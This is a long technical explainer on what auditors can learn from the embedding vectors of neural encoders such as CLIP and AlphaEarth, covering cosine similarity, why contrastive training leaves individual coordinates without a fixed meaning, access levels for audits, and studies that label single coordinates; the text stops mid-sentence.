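# What can be inspected in the embedding vectors of opaque neural encoders

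## What an encoder produces and what an auditor can see

A neural encoder is a trained neural network that maps an input, such as an image or a text, to a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding vector. Comparing two vectors takes far less computation than comparing two photographs or documents, and many systems rely on this. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the developer guide to the company's text encoders, lists search, clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification among the uses. A search system built on embeddings encodes every document in advance, encodes each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to the query's.

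The numbers in an embedding vector have no labels. The sample vector in OpenAI's guide, for example, begins −0.0069, −0.0053, with nothing to indicate what either number represents. This matters when someone has to check or contest a decision based on the vector.

The running example in this report is an invented case. An insurer runs every claim photo through an image encoder and stores the output, a vector of 512 numbers. If a new photo's vector has a cosine similarity above 0.92 to that of any earlier photo, the system flags the claim as a possible reuse of an old picture. A customer learns that the system flagged her claim, and she asks why.

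### From input to vector

Software changes a photo before it reaches the network. ViT-B/32, one of the CLIP image encoders introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), accepts only squares of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The software therefore has to shrink and crop each picture. If it scales the short side to 224 pixels and keeps the central square, a photo in the common 4:3 format loses a quarter of its area, and nothing in the lost strips can affect the vector. *Understanding CLIP image pipeline* (2021), a walk-through of the code, shows that the software then subtracts a fixed mean from each of the three colour channels and divides by a fixed standard deviation.

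Text goes through similar changes. The software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and drops whatever exceeds a limit, which is 76 tokens in CLIP's text encoder and 512 in the Persian search encoder of *Yalda-Embedding* (2026). CLIP also converts text to lower case, so two captions that differ only in their capitals get the same vector. Some encoders add words. *Yalda-Embedding* puts a fixed instruction in front of each search query but not in front of documents, so the same sentence can have one vector as a query and another as a document. An auditor who encodes a text again without the right prefix will get the wrong vector.

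The network processes its input in pieces. ViT-B/32 divides its square image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and a text encoder works on tokens. Each layer recomputes every piece's vector using the vectors of the other pieces. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google text encoder with 24 such layers and 768 numbers per token. After that much mixing, the vector at a token's position no longer represents that token alone. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a warning to anyone who tries to explain a score by matching tokens.

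Pooling then reduces the many vectors to one, whatever the length of the input. EmbeddingGemma averages them. Other encoders keep only the last token's vector, and *Focus On Facts* (2026) justifies this choice by arguing that an average may dilute a small factual change across all the tokens. On a multilingual benchmark, Schechter Vera and colleagues found that averaging scored slightly higher, at 53.6 points against 52.6 to 53.1 for the alternatives. The benchmark covers many tasks, so this result does not settle which method registers a single altered figure in a long document. After pooling, some encoders apply a linear projection, which replaces each number with a weighted sum of all of them. CLIP applies one projection, and EmbeddingGemma applies two, which expand the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduce it back to 768. Others, including *Yalda-Embedding*, use the pooled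 vector directly.

The last step divides the vector by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so that every vector has length 1. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes this normalisation as standard practice for text. OpenAI lets customers cut a 3,072-number vector to fewer numbers, and according to its *Embeddings FAQ* the resulting vector also has length 1. Normalisation discards any information in the original length and keeps only the vector's direction.

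### Coordinates, directions and cosine similarity

A coordinate is one number in the vector, identified by its position, such as the 217th number in the vector for the customer's photo. A direction is any line through the space of possible vectors, and it usually mixes many coordinates with different weights.

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) show how cosine similarity is calculated. To get their dot product, we multiply the numbers in each position and add the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so here it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, the cosine of an angle of about 16 degrees. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Normalisation scales the vectors to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is already the cosine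 similarity, 0.96.

These two vectors differ on both coordinates. But they have the same value, 0.99, along the direction halfway between the axes, and differ only along the perpendicular direction, where one has −0.14 and the other +0.14. The products along the two new axes still add up to 0.96, because rotating the axes does not change the angles between vectors.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so the insurer's threshold of 0.92 corresponds to a distance of 0.4, or an angle of about 23 degrees. Anyone who holds the two vectors can check the score and list the 512 products that add up to it. The list does not explain the score, because nobody knows what any of the products represents. Opitz and colleagues point out the same problem in text search, where a high score may reflect shared meaning, a looser relatedness or merely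 shared words, and the score alone does not show which.

### How training decides which inputs lie close together

Contrastive training teaches an encoder similarity from examples rather than from a written definition. It adjusts the weights, the network's learned numbers, so that matching pairs get a higher cosine similarity and non-matching pairs a lower one. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes N pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, raises the N similarities of the true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. At their batch size of 32,768, one step covers about a billion pairings.

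The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has this form for image *i*:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small lead counts. The fraction is the true caption's share of the total. With one rival caption and $\tau$ at 0.07, CLIP's starting value, similarities of 0.3 for the true caption and 0.2 for the rival give the true caption a share of about 81 per cent. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 give the same share. CLIP's loss averages this term over all images and a corresponding term over all captions. It therefore rewards a lead over the alternatives, and does not give a score such as 0.92 a fixed meaning.

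EmbeddingGemma, a text-search encoder, is trained to match a query with a passage that answers it. Some training examples also include a "hard negative", a wrong passage that is difficult to tell from the right one. A second loss spreads the vectors over the space, and a third pulls them towards those of Gemini Embedding, a larger Google encoder. *Yalda-Embedding* uses no hard negatives and treats every other document in the batch as a non-match.

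The choice of training pairs affects which photos the insurer's encoder would score as similar. Radford and colleagues first tried to find duplicate images by looking for nearest neighbours among a model's own embedding vectors. Different objects that people would describe in the same words, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity. Some copies of a single image containing fur or stripes scored surprisingly low after being resized with two different algorithms. The team instead trained a separate encoder on pairs made up of an image and a copy altered with crops, compression and colour shifts. They report no error rates, so we don't know how often either failure occurs. Still, if the insurer's encoder learned from captions, photos of two unrelated cars with dented silver doors could plausibly have a similarity above 0.92.

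### Two senses of "opaque"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that "black box" can mean a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a proprietary one. "Opaque" is also used in both senses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the term "proprietary opacity" for deliberate concealment by the operator. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) groups secrecy with poor documentation as conditions that people can and should fix, and distinguishes both from opacity that persists even when experts can inspect the internals.

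OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights, so CLIP is opaque only because its numbers are unreadable. OpenAI's current text encoders, which customers reach through a programming interface, are also unreadable, and the company withholds their code and weights. If a court ordered the insurer's supplier to hand over its weights, the secrecy would end, but every coordinate would still be unlabelled.

### What each level of access permits

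*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the full system. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, training data and deployment details. A slightly different division is more useful for embedding vectors, because an auditor may have a database of vectors but no way to encode new inputs. In the table, a probe is a small model trained to predict a known property of the input from its vector.

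| Access | Tests it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vectors only | Recompute similarity scores; list nearest neighbours; find identical vectors; train probes, if labels for the stored items exist | Encoding a new input; confirming which photo produced a vector |
| Right to submit inputs | Encode a claimed photo again and compare; alter one thing in a photo and measure the effect; run test sets; train probes on new labelled inputs | Tracing a score through the network; holding the encoder's version fixed |
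| Weights | Run the same tests on a fixed copy; examine the internal layers; attribute a score to parts of the two inputs; retrain the encoder to see what changes | The training pairs; what the deployed system did on a given day |
| Training data and logs | Examine which pairs training counted as matches; establish the input, encoder version, threshold and action behind a decision | New experiments, unless other access comes with the records |

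*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least include the right to submit inputs, because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But those results apply only to the version the auditor tested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) observe in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a framework for investigations after an incident, that providers can update a model silently, and they list proof of the model version among the unsolved problems. Casper and colleagues add that there are so many possible inputs that these tests can miss failures the auditor did not think to look for. An auditor's reach also depends on the output, and one who receives all 512 numbers can do far more than one who learns only whether the insurer's system raised a flag.

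An auditor who has the encoder's weights can also use methods that trace a score back to the inputs. The methods that Opitz and colleagues review run calculations backwards through the network twice for each coordinate, or 1,024 times for one pair of the insurer's photos. An auditor cannot do this through an interface that returns only vectors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that access to the weights does not usually include access to the training data.

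Different parties can hold different kinds of access in the table, so its rows do not run from least to most access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign logs to the firm that deploys a model and training data to the firm that built it, whereas Casper and colleagues class both as outside the box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's division fits an insurer that rents its encoder. The insurer has the vectors and the logs and can submit photos, while the supplier has the weights and the training pairs but may never see a claim, and the customer has only her photo and a letter.

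### Four questions in one

"Can the vector be inspected?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

1. What does a coordinate mean? If the 217th number for the customer's photo is 0.08, does that number record anything about the picture?
2. What information does the vector hold? The 512 numbers together may reveal the make of the car or the time of day, even if no single number does.
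3. What does the encoder treat as alike? This concerns which changes to a photo leave its vector nearly where it was, and which unrelated photos land close by.
4. What went into the encoder, and what did the system then do? The answer names a file, its preprocessing, an encoder version, a score, a threshold and an action.

An answer to one question can mislead about another. In the two-coordinate example above, the vectors have a similarity of 0.96, yet a probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate (−0.14 or +0.14) always distinguishes them. Similarly, vectors can hold the detail that distinguishes two cars even when their similarity score is high.

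The customer's complaint first raises the fourth question. She needs to know which earlier photo matched hers, what the score was, and whether the insurer encoded the picture she sent. Logs and a second run of the encoder can establish this without anyone interpreting the coordinates. Even a complete dictionary of the 512 coordinates, if anyone had one, would not identify the earlier photo. If the records are in order, the third question is whether this encoder gives high scores to unrelated photos of similar damage, or whether the earlier photo is a near match for a great many claims.

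## Why training does not fix the meaning of a single coordinate

The contrastive loss alone does not determine what a single coordinate means, because it compares vectors only through their dot products. Rotating all the vectors together about the origin changes the numbers at each position but leaves every dot product, and so the loss, unchanged. An encoder whose 217th number tracks rust therefore has the same loss as a rotated copy in which traces of rust appear in all 512 numbers.

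### The proof and a worked example

A rotation is a change of axes that leaves every length and every angle between vectors as it was. The term here includes mirror images. We can write a rotation as a square matrix $R$, which turns a vector $x$ into $Rx$. Such a matrix has the property $R^\top R = I$, where $R^\top$ is $R$ with its rows and columns swapped and $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The dot product of two rotated vectors is then

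$$(Rx)^\top (Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\, y = x^\top y,$$

the same as before. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so lengths stay the same too, and so do cosine similarities. CLIP's loss takes nothing from the vectors except the similarities $s_{ij}$, so a rotation cannot raise or lower it.

The rotated encoder is a real network with the same architecture. Anyone with CLIP's weights can multiply its two final projection matrices by the same rotation matrix $R$ and get a model with the same loss and search results but different numbers in its vectors.

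Three vectors of length 1 are enough to show the effect. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces each (x, y) with ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Item | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| b | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.141, 0.990) |
| c | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) |

The similarity of a and b is 0.8 before the rotation and 0.707 × 0.141 + 0.707 × 0.990 ≈ 0.8 after it. The similarity of b and c stays at 0.6, and that of a and c stays at 0. But an auditor who names the second coordinate after the item that scores highest on it will name it after c before the rotation and after b afterwards. Before the rotation, c scores 1 on that coordinate. After it, b scores 0.990, while a and c both score 0.707. If c is a photo of a wheel and b is a photo of a whole car, the auditor will call the same coordinate "wheels" in one encoder and "cars" in the other, although the two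 encoders give identical search results.

A theorem in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that if a training objective puts no constraint on the vectors and depends only on their pairwise similarities or distances, then any rotation of an optimal solution is also optimal. This covers most contrastive losses. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) points out that using class labels to choose the matching pairs does not prevent this, because the loss still compares vectors only by their dot products.

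Training without a contrastive loss can also leave individual coordinates without a fixed meaning. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) studies models that turn categories into vectors and pass them to a linear prediction layer. Rotating the vectors and the layer's weights together leaves every prediction unchanged, and Papageorgiou advises against interpreting specific coordinate values. However, a linear probe that uses all the coordinates can be rotated with the vectors without losing accuracy.

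### How much freedom different constraints leave

*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) describes what remains undetermined in pairs of encoders that score two inputs by the dot product of their embeddings, as CLIP does with an image and a text.

If the vectors are not normalised, we can multiply all image vectors by the same invertible matrix and all text vectors by its inverse transpose without changing any image–text dot product. For 512 coordinates, that matrix has 512², or 262,144, free entries.

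Cosine normalisation scales the vectors of both encoders to length 1. Zhao and Li prove that, if the vectors spread out in all directions, the only remaining freedom is to apply the same rotation to both encoders' vectors. In 512 dimensions, such a rotation still has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free angles. These rotations preserve lengths and dot products, and therefore everything an auditor can compute from them, including nearest neighbours, clusters and the insurer's scores.

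A non-negativity constraint forbids coordinates below zero. One way to impose it is to end the encoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, a and c lie on the axes, so any rotation other than swapping the two axes pushes one of them below zero. If b were the only item, it could turn by 37 degrees one way or 53 degrees the other before a coordinate became negative. Ruling out other rotations therefore requires items like a and c. Wang and colleagues require each latent class (a group from which training draws its matching pairs) to contain at least one item that belongs to no other class. Under such conditions, the coordinates can only be reordered and stretched.

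Wang and colleagues derive an ideal solution in which each coordinate is proportional to the probability that the input belongs to one latent class. Each coordinate is then interpretable, but the solution requires as many coordinates as there are latent classes. If each matching pair consists of altered copies of one photo, every photo could be its own class, and 512 coordinates would be far too few.

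Wang and colleagues found that adding a ReLU made about 90 per cent of the coordinates zero for any given image, and made the images that activate a coordinate more likely to share a class. It also left some coordinates unused, in one case 86 of 512. The resulting vectors cannot represent some relationships, because the dot product of two non-negative vectors is never negative.

Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between coordinates. In Zhao and Li's version, the coordinates within each encoder are uncorrelated. The text coordinates all have the same mean square, and the image coordinates are ordered by decreasing mean square. The coordinates then match what Zhao and Li call interaction modes, which are pairs of patterns, one for each encoder, whose products add up to the score. If the modes differ in strength, setting their order leaves only their signs undetermined.

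A ban on correlation rules out a rotation of two coordinates only if their mean squares differ. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean squares of 4 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a mean square of 2.5 and their average product rises from 0 to 1.5, which the ban forbids. If both mean squares start at 1, they stay at 1 and the average product stays at 0, so the rotation is undetectable. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that any rotation of vectors whitened to equal variance is also white. An auditor who reads in a supplier's documentation that an encoder uses whitening should ask whether it equalizes the variances or only removes correlations.

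### A test with known axes

Zhao and Li tested seven schemes on an artificial task with known true modes, using linear encoders and four random seeds per scheme. In the table, an alignment of 1 means that an encoder's coordinates match the true modes after the best reordering and sign changes.

| Constraint | What stays free | Alignment, first and second encoder | Squared error of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
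| None | Any invertible matrix | 0.605, 0.619 | 0.0004 |
| Length 1, one encoder only | Almost any invertible matrix | 0.561, 0.420 | 0.0092 |
| Equal spread per coordinate, one encoder only | Rotations and shears | 0.607, 0.593 | 0.0004 |
| Length 1, both encoders (cosine) | Rotations | 0.529, 0.550 | 0.0568 |
| Non-negative, both encoders | Reordering and stretching | 0.576, 0.446 | 4.251 |
| Soft whitening (a penalty) | Little, if the penalty is heavy enough | 0.651, 0.549 | 0.0169 |
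| Hard whitening (an exact constraint) | Reordering and signs | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.0004 |

Hard whitening predicts the scores as well as no constraint does, but only hard whitening finds the true modes, and it finds the same ones from every seed. We can conclude little about non-negativity from its poor result, because the task contains negative relationships that non-negative encoders cannot represent, as the large error shows. Soft whitening did not come close to hard whitening, although in theory the two should converge as the penalty grows.

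Hard whitening also needs enough data and clearly separated modes. In a further test by Zhao and Li, the error in the recovered modes fell from 0.198 with 200 samples to 0.024 with 12,800. With 3,200 samples, narrowing the gap between the modes' squared strengths from 0.90 to 0.23 raised the error from 0.043 to 0.246. The modes depend on the inputs too, so an insurer that whitens its vectors on photos of cars may get different axes from one that uses photos of houses. Even when an axis is stable, someone still has to find out what it tracks.

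### Separately trained CLIP models

Zhao and Li also compared pretrained CLIP models. They paired OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, a different collection of images and captions, and then with RN50, an OpenAI model of a different architecture. The inputs were 64 test images from each of 49 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled images. A probe trained on one model's coordinates scored 0.28 when applied to the other's, and 0.92 after Zhao and Li fitted a single rotation between the two sets of vectors.

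This suggests that the two models hold much the same information about these classes, but along axes that are rotated relative to each other. However, Zhao and Li first reduced each vector to 32 numbers, using the directions in which the image vectors vary most. The score of 0.28 is therefore not a direct comparison of the models' original coordinates, and the 0.92 applies only to the part of the vectors that the reduction kept.

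Whitening made the axes somewhat more useful. The six strongest whitened modes explained 90 per cent of the variation between natural and man-made things, compared with 48 per cent for the six main directions without whitening. The gain was small for animals versus everything else, from 88 to 92 per cent. Agreement between the axes of different models rose from 0.72 to 0.77 for the two ViT-B/32 models and from 0.62 to 0.84 across architectures. Both remained well below the perfect agreement in the artificial task.

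Balestriero and LeCun prove, for a related family of training methods, that separately trained encoders agree up to a single rotation if their training pairs connect the same underlying scenes. Finding the rotation takes as many matched items as there are coordinates, so 512 suitable photos would be enough for the insurer. The proof assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the optimum is unique apart from rotations, which may not hold in practice. Still, if the supplier retrains its encoder from a new random start, the new version could rank photos much as the old one did while its 217th number tracks something different.

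### When even cosine similarity is arbitrary

Rotations preserve cosine similarities, but some training objectives allow changes that alter them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for matrix factorisation, a linear method that recommender systems use to predict which items a user will choose. Each user and each item has a vector, and the prediction is the dot product of the two vectors, without normalisation. Training penalises large values to limit overfitting.

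When the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, one for users and one for items, we can double a coordinate in every user vector and halve it in every item vector without changing the predictions or the penalty. But this changes the angles between items. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we halve the second coordinate, they become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a similarity of 0.6. If we double it instead, the similarity is −0.6. All three versions give the same recommendations, as long as we make the opposite change to the user vectors.

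Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which a permitted rescaling gives any two different items a cosine similarity of zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three moderate rescalings of one trained model produced very different similarities between items. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, rescaling changes the penalty, so the cosine similarities become unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique values are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

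The proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but do not demonstrate it. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training on unnormalised dot products and then measuring cosines, and proves that the freedom to rescale disappears when the vectors must have length 1. This fits Zhao and Li's result for cosine normalisation. Steck and colleagues themselves list training on cosine similarity as a remedy, and CLIP is trained this way.

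The insurer should therefore ask its supplier whether the loss used normalised vectors. It can't tell from the stored vectors, because software can scale any vector to length 1 after training. The insurer should also be careful with whitening. Zhao and Li point out that whitening requires no retraining and leaves CLIP's image–text scores unchanged. But it can stretch the image vectors and compensate in the text vectors. The insurer compares images with images, so its threshold of 0.92 would then apply to different similarities.

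### What can favour particular axes

Zhao and Li conclude that the coordinates of a cosine-normalised embedding "carry no intrinsic meaning", which is correct if "intrinsic" means guaranteed by the loss. But a trained encoder has one particular set of weights, and its 217th coordinate could still track rust even though a rotated encoder would perform equally well. The proof shows that the loss does not determine the axes, though something else may.

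Suppose nothing in training favours a particular axis. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training with them. If the random starting weights also favour no axis, every rotated outcome is equally likely, and a coordinate would match a human concept only by chance. Real training differs from this simplified case in several ways.

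Networks contain operations that act on each number separately, such as ReLU. Applying ReLU to the rotated c, (−0.707, 0.707), gives (0, 0.707). Applying it to the original c, (0, 1), and then rotating gives (−0.707, 0.707). The results differ, so the effect of ReLU depends on the choice of axes. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a fixed operation of this kind can be swapped in order with every rotation, without changing the result, only if it is linear. The proof concerns the rules that update a network's weights, but the same algebra applies to the network's layers.

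These operations may not directly affect the axes of the output. CLIP's final projection and normalisation, for example, treat all axes alike. Some other encoders output the vector that each layer adds to and passes on. *ARO* (2026) shows that this vector can also rotate freely in transformers that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, as long as every matrix connected to it rotates to match. So the units inside a layer can have preferred axes even when the architecture does not give the output any.

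The choice of optimiser can also make training depend on the axes. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, sets a separate step size for each weight using the squares of its past gradients, the slopes of the loss. These squares depend on the axes. The gradient (1, 0) has squares (1, 0), but rotating it by 45 degrees changes the squares to (0.5, 0.5). Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads, the parts that combine information from different tokens. The two models stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they began to differ at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56 per cent.

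*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating the whole space of weights makes Adam perform worse, and that rotating each layer separately degrades its performance less. The axes therefore affect how Adam trains a network, but these findings don't show that the output coordinates become easier to read.

A sparsity penalty acts on the output more directly, by encouraging vectors with many zeros. A common version adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. For the three example vectors, that sum is 3.4 before the turn and 3.96 after it, so the original axes give a lower penalty. The sum of squares, another common penalty, is 3 in both cases and so can't distinguish between them. Samanta and colleagues go further by reserving a block of coordinates for each class and penalising any activity outside it. With 512 coordinates and 100 classes,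 each class gets five coordinates and training suppresses the remaining 12. The designer therefore decides what each block stands for, although a single coordinate within a block can still mix several properties.

Training a model to match another model's vectors also breaks the symmetry. EmbeddingGemma is trained to match the vectors of Gemini Embedding, so rotating its own vectors would increase the loss. This fixes EmbeddingGemma's axes, but only to whatever axes the larger model happened to have.

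Matryoshka training orders the coordinates by importance so that users can shorten a vector and still search with it. It computes the loss several times, for example on the first 64 numbers, the first 128, the first 256 and all 512, and adds the results. A rotation that mixes the 10th coordinate with the 300th changes the first 64 numbers, and so changes the loss. In the two-coordinate example, the rotation reduces the product of the first coordinates of a and b from 0.8 to 0.1.

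Rotations within a block are still free. Cuts at 64, 128, 256 and 512 create four blocks, which together have 44,800 free angles, about a third of the original 130,816. A coordinate's position then indicates roughly how much the shortened vectors depend on its block, but not what the coordinate represents. The 217th number, for example, could be swapped with the 218th without changing the training loss.

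## Experiments on single coordinates

Even if training does not favour any particular axes, an encoder's individual coordinates may track recognisable properties. Much of the recent work testing this uses AlphaEarth, Google's encoder for satellite data, which Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEarth Foundations*. For each 10-metre square of land and each year, it produces a vector of length 1 with 64 coordinates, labelled A00 to A63. Google publishes the vectors, and independent measurements of vegetation, moisture and temperature exist for many of the same places, so anyone can compare the two without access to the network.

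### Correlations with physical measurements

Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, collected 12.1 million vectors by sampling the contiguous United States at intervals of about 2.75 kilometres for 2017 to 2023. Using a million of them, Rahman calculated the Spearman correlation between each coordinate and each of 26 environmental variables. This measure compares the rank order of two quantities and runs from −1 to 1. Rahman then labelled each coordinate with the variable it correlated with most strongly. For A57, for example, that was precipitation, with a correlation of 0.78.

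Models that used all 64 coordinates did much better. Their R², the share of a variable's variation that the predictions account for, exceeded 0.90 for 12 of the 26 variables. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026), reports the same result but gives the number as 14. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a model can score well by memorising the area around each test point. To test for this, Rahman divided the country into blocks of two by two degrees and tested each model on blocks excluded from its training. R² fell by only 0.017 on average.

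In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues reported a similar study of farm fields in Morocco. They condensed three years of monthly satellite measurements into 272 numbers per field, such as the mean of a vegetation index or the timing of its peak. For each number, they compared the best single coordinate with a model that used all 64 coordinates, tested on held-out fields.

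| Property | Best single coordinate | Its correlation | R² from all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation index, mean (Landsat) | A49 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Moisture index, mean (Landsat) | A38 | −0.72 | 0.93 |
| Short-wave infrared, mean (Sentinel-2) | A30 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Radar reflection, mean (Sentinel-1) | A25 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Timing of the vegetation peak (Landsat) | A13 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Their published table lists an R² of 0.20 for the mean vegetation index from Sentinel-2, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.90. The text gives 0.90 twice, the Landsat version of the same index reaches 0.91, and the neighbouring rows are in descending order, with 0.91 above this entry and 0.89 below it. The correlation in the same row, 0.77, also differs from the 0.72 in the text.

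A correlation of 0.72 means that a coordinate accounts for about half of the variation in rank order (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The rest of the recoverable information about moisture or vegetation lies in the other coordinates. A plain weighted sum of the 64 numbers was the better model for 30 of the 32 averages that El Moussaoui and colleagues analysed. So the vector has a direction for moisture, and A38 is only roughly aligned with it.

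The low score for peak timing has a different cause: even the full vector holds little information about it. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, found a similar gap for small wildfires in the south-eastern United States, where the undergrowth recovers within a year. They measured the distance between the vectors of burned and unburned land after each fire, relative to the largest distance before it. The median ratio was 1.09 in AlphaEarth, where 1 means no change, and 1.56 in Tessera, another satellite encoder. Searching AlphaEarth's coordinates won't find a good detector for an event that barely affects the vector.

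### Why the labels do not travel well

A38 correlates with the moisture index at −0.72 and with a bare-soil index at 0.68. Both indices use near-infrared and short-wave infrared light, with opposite signs, so they tend to move in opposite directions. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations whether A38 tracks wetness, bare ground or something else that correlates with both.

The US and Moroccan studies also differ on which coordinate tracks vegetation. Rahman and colleagues name A48, with a correlation of 0.73, and El Moussaoui and colleagues name A49. Both studies use the same encoder but different vegetation indices, and one covers land ranging from desert to forest while the other covers farmland. The coordinate that correlates most strongly with vegetation may differ from place to place.

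Rahman and colleagues tested this variation within the United States. They trained linear probes to predict the same property in different places and compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity between a local direction and the nationwide one was 0.14 for precipitation and 0.36 for elevation, against about 0.10 for random directions. They fitted each local probe's 64 weights to only 100 neighbouring points, so some of the disagreement may be noise. They also allow that the climate and terrain themselves may vary in different ways from place to place. They warn that calling A59 a temperature coordinate does not mean that A59 alone represents temperature.

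Software already uses labels for single coordinates. Rahman built a system that looks up each coordinate's meaning in a dictionary and passes it to a language model. These meanings include a rule that higher values of A57 indicate wetter climates. The follow-up calls the dictionary only "locally approximate".

A coordinate can also be useful to a classifier without having a single meaning. Young and Keshav found that coordinate 47 of Tessera's 128 separated crops well in part of Iowa. Of the 2 per cent of squares with the lowest values, 93 per cent were corn. Of the 2 per cent with the highest values, 68 per cent were developed land, such as buildings and roads. Soy had values in between.

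### Land cover from a few coordinates

In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested how many coordinates a classifier needs. They ran more than 130,000 experiments, each in a rectangle of land chosen largely at random. In each experiment, they trained a model to distinguish one type of land cover, such as water or cropland, from the other ten. The model consisted of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. The team ranked the 64 coordinates by how much they contributed to the model, then retrained it on the top coordinate alone, the top two, and so on up to 30.

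The models reached 98 per cent of their original performance with between 2 and 12 of the 64 coordinates. Water needed two, mangroves four, built-up land five and cropland eight, while shrubland and moss or lichen needed 12. The threshold is relative to each model's performance with all 64 coordinates, so a model that was originally 90 per cent accurate passes at 88.2 per cent.

Each experiment ranked the coordinates separately, so the result also does not show that the same few would work everywhere. Coordinate A64, which Benavides-Martínez and colleagues describe as exclusive to permanent water, ranked in the top two in only about 14 per cent of the water experiments. That is still well above the 3 per cent expected by chance.

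The team used these rankings to assign each land-cover type a set of coordinates. They call a coordinate a specialist if it belongs to one set and a generalist if it belongs to several, and they conclude that the vector is organised hierarchically. We can compare their counts of specialists and generalists with those expected if each land-cover type were assigned a random set of the same size.

| Number of land-cover types a coordinate serves | Coordinates reported | Expected from random draws |
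|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 |
| One | 20 | 24 |
| Two | 11 | 16 |
| Three | 9 | 6 |
| Four or more | 3 | 2 |

Random draws would produce even more specialists than the study found, so the existence of specialists and generalists is weak evidence of a hierarchy. Individual pairings, such as A64 with water, may still be real.

The 21 coordinates in the first row are not necessarily empty. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues suggest that they may hold information that land-cover classification does not use. The team numbers the coordinates from A01 to A64 and does not say how these labels correspond to Google's. If the labels match, A49, the vegetation coordinate from Morocco, is one of the 21. If the team's labels are one higher, it is their cropland specialist, A50. In both cases, the 21 include A38, the best single correlate of moisture in Morocco.

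### What randomly rotated axes would show

None of these studies compares the 64 given axes with randomly rotated ones. Rahman and colleagues use random directions as a baseline for other questions, such as whether local and nationwide directions agree, but they do not repeat the search for labels on rotated vectors.

The comparison is necessary because a random axis can have a high correlation with a physical property. In the US data, a single direction accounts for 17.6 per cent of the variation in the vectors, about 11 times an even share. It draws most heavily on coordinates that Rahman had linked to moisture and vegetation. Suppose that some property follows this direction perfectly. If we rotate the axes at random, each new coordinate mixes all 64 old ones, but the strong direction still shows through in many of them. For a direction with a share *s* of the variation, the highest correlation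 among the new coordinates, ignoring sign, is typically about

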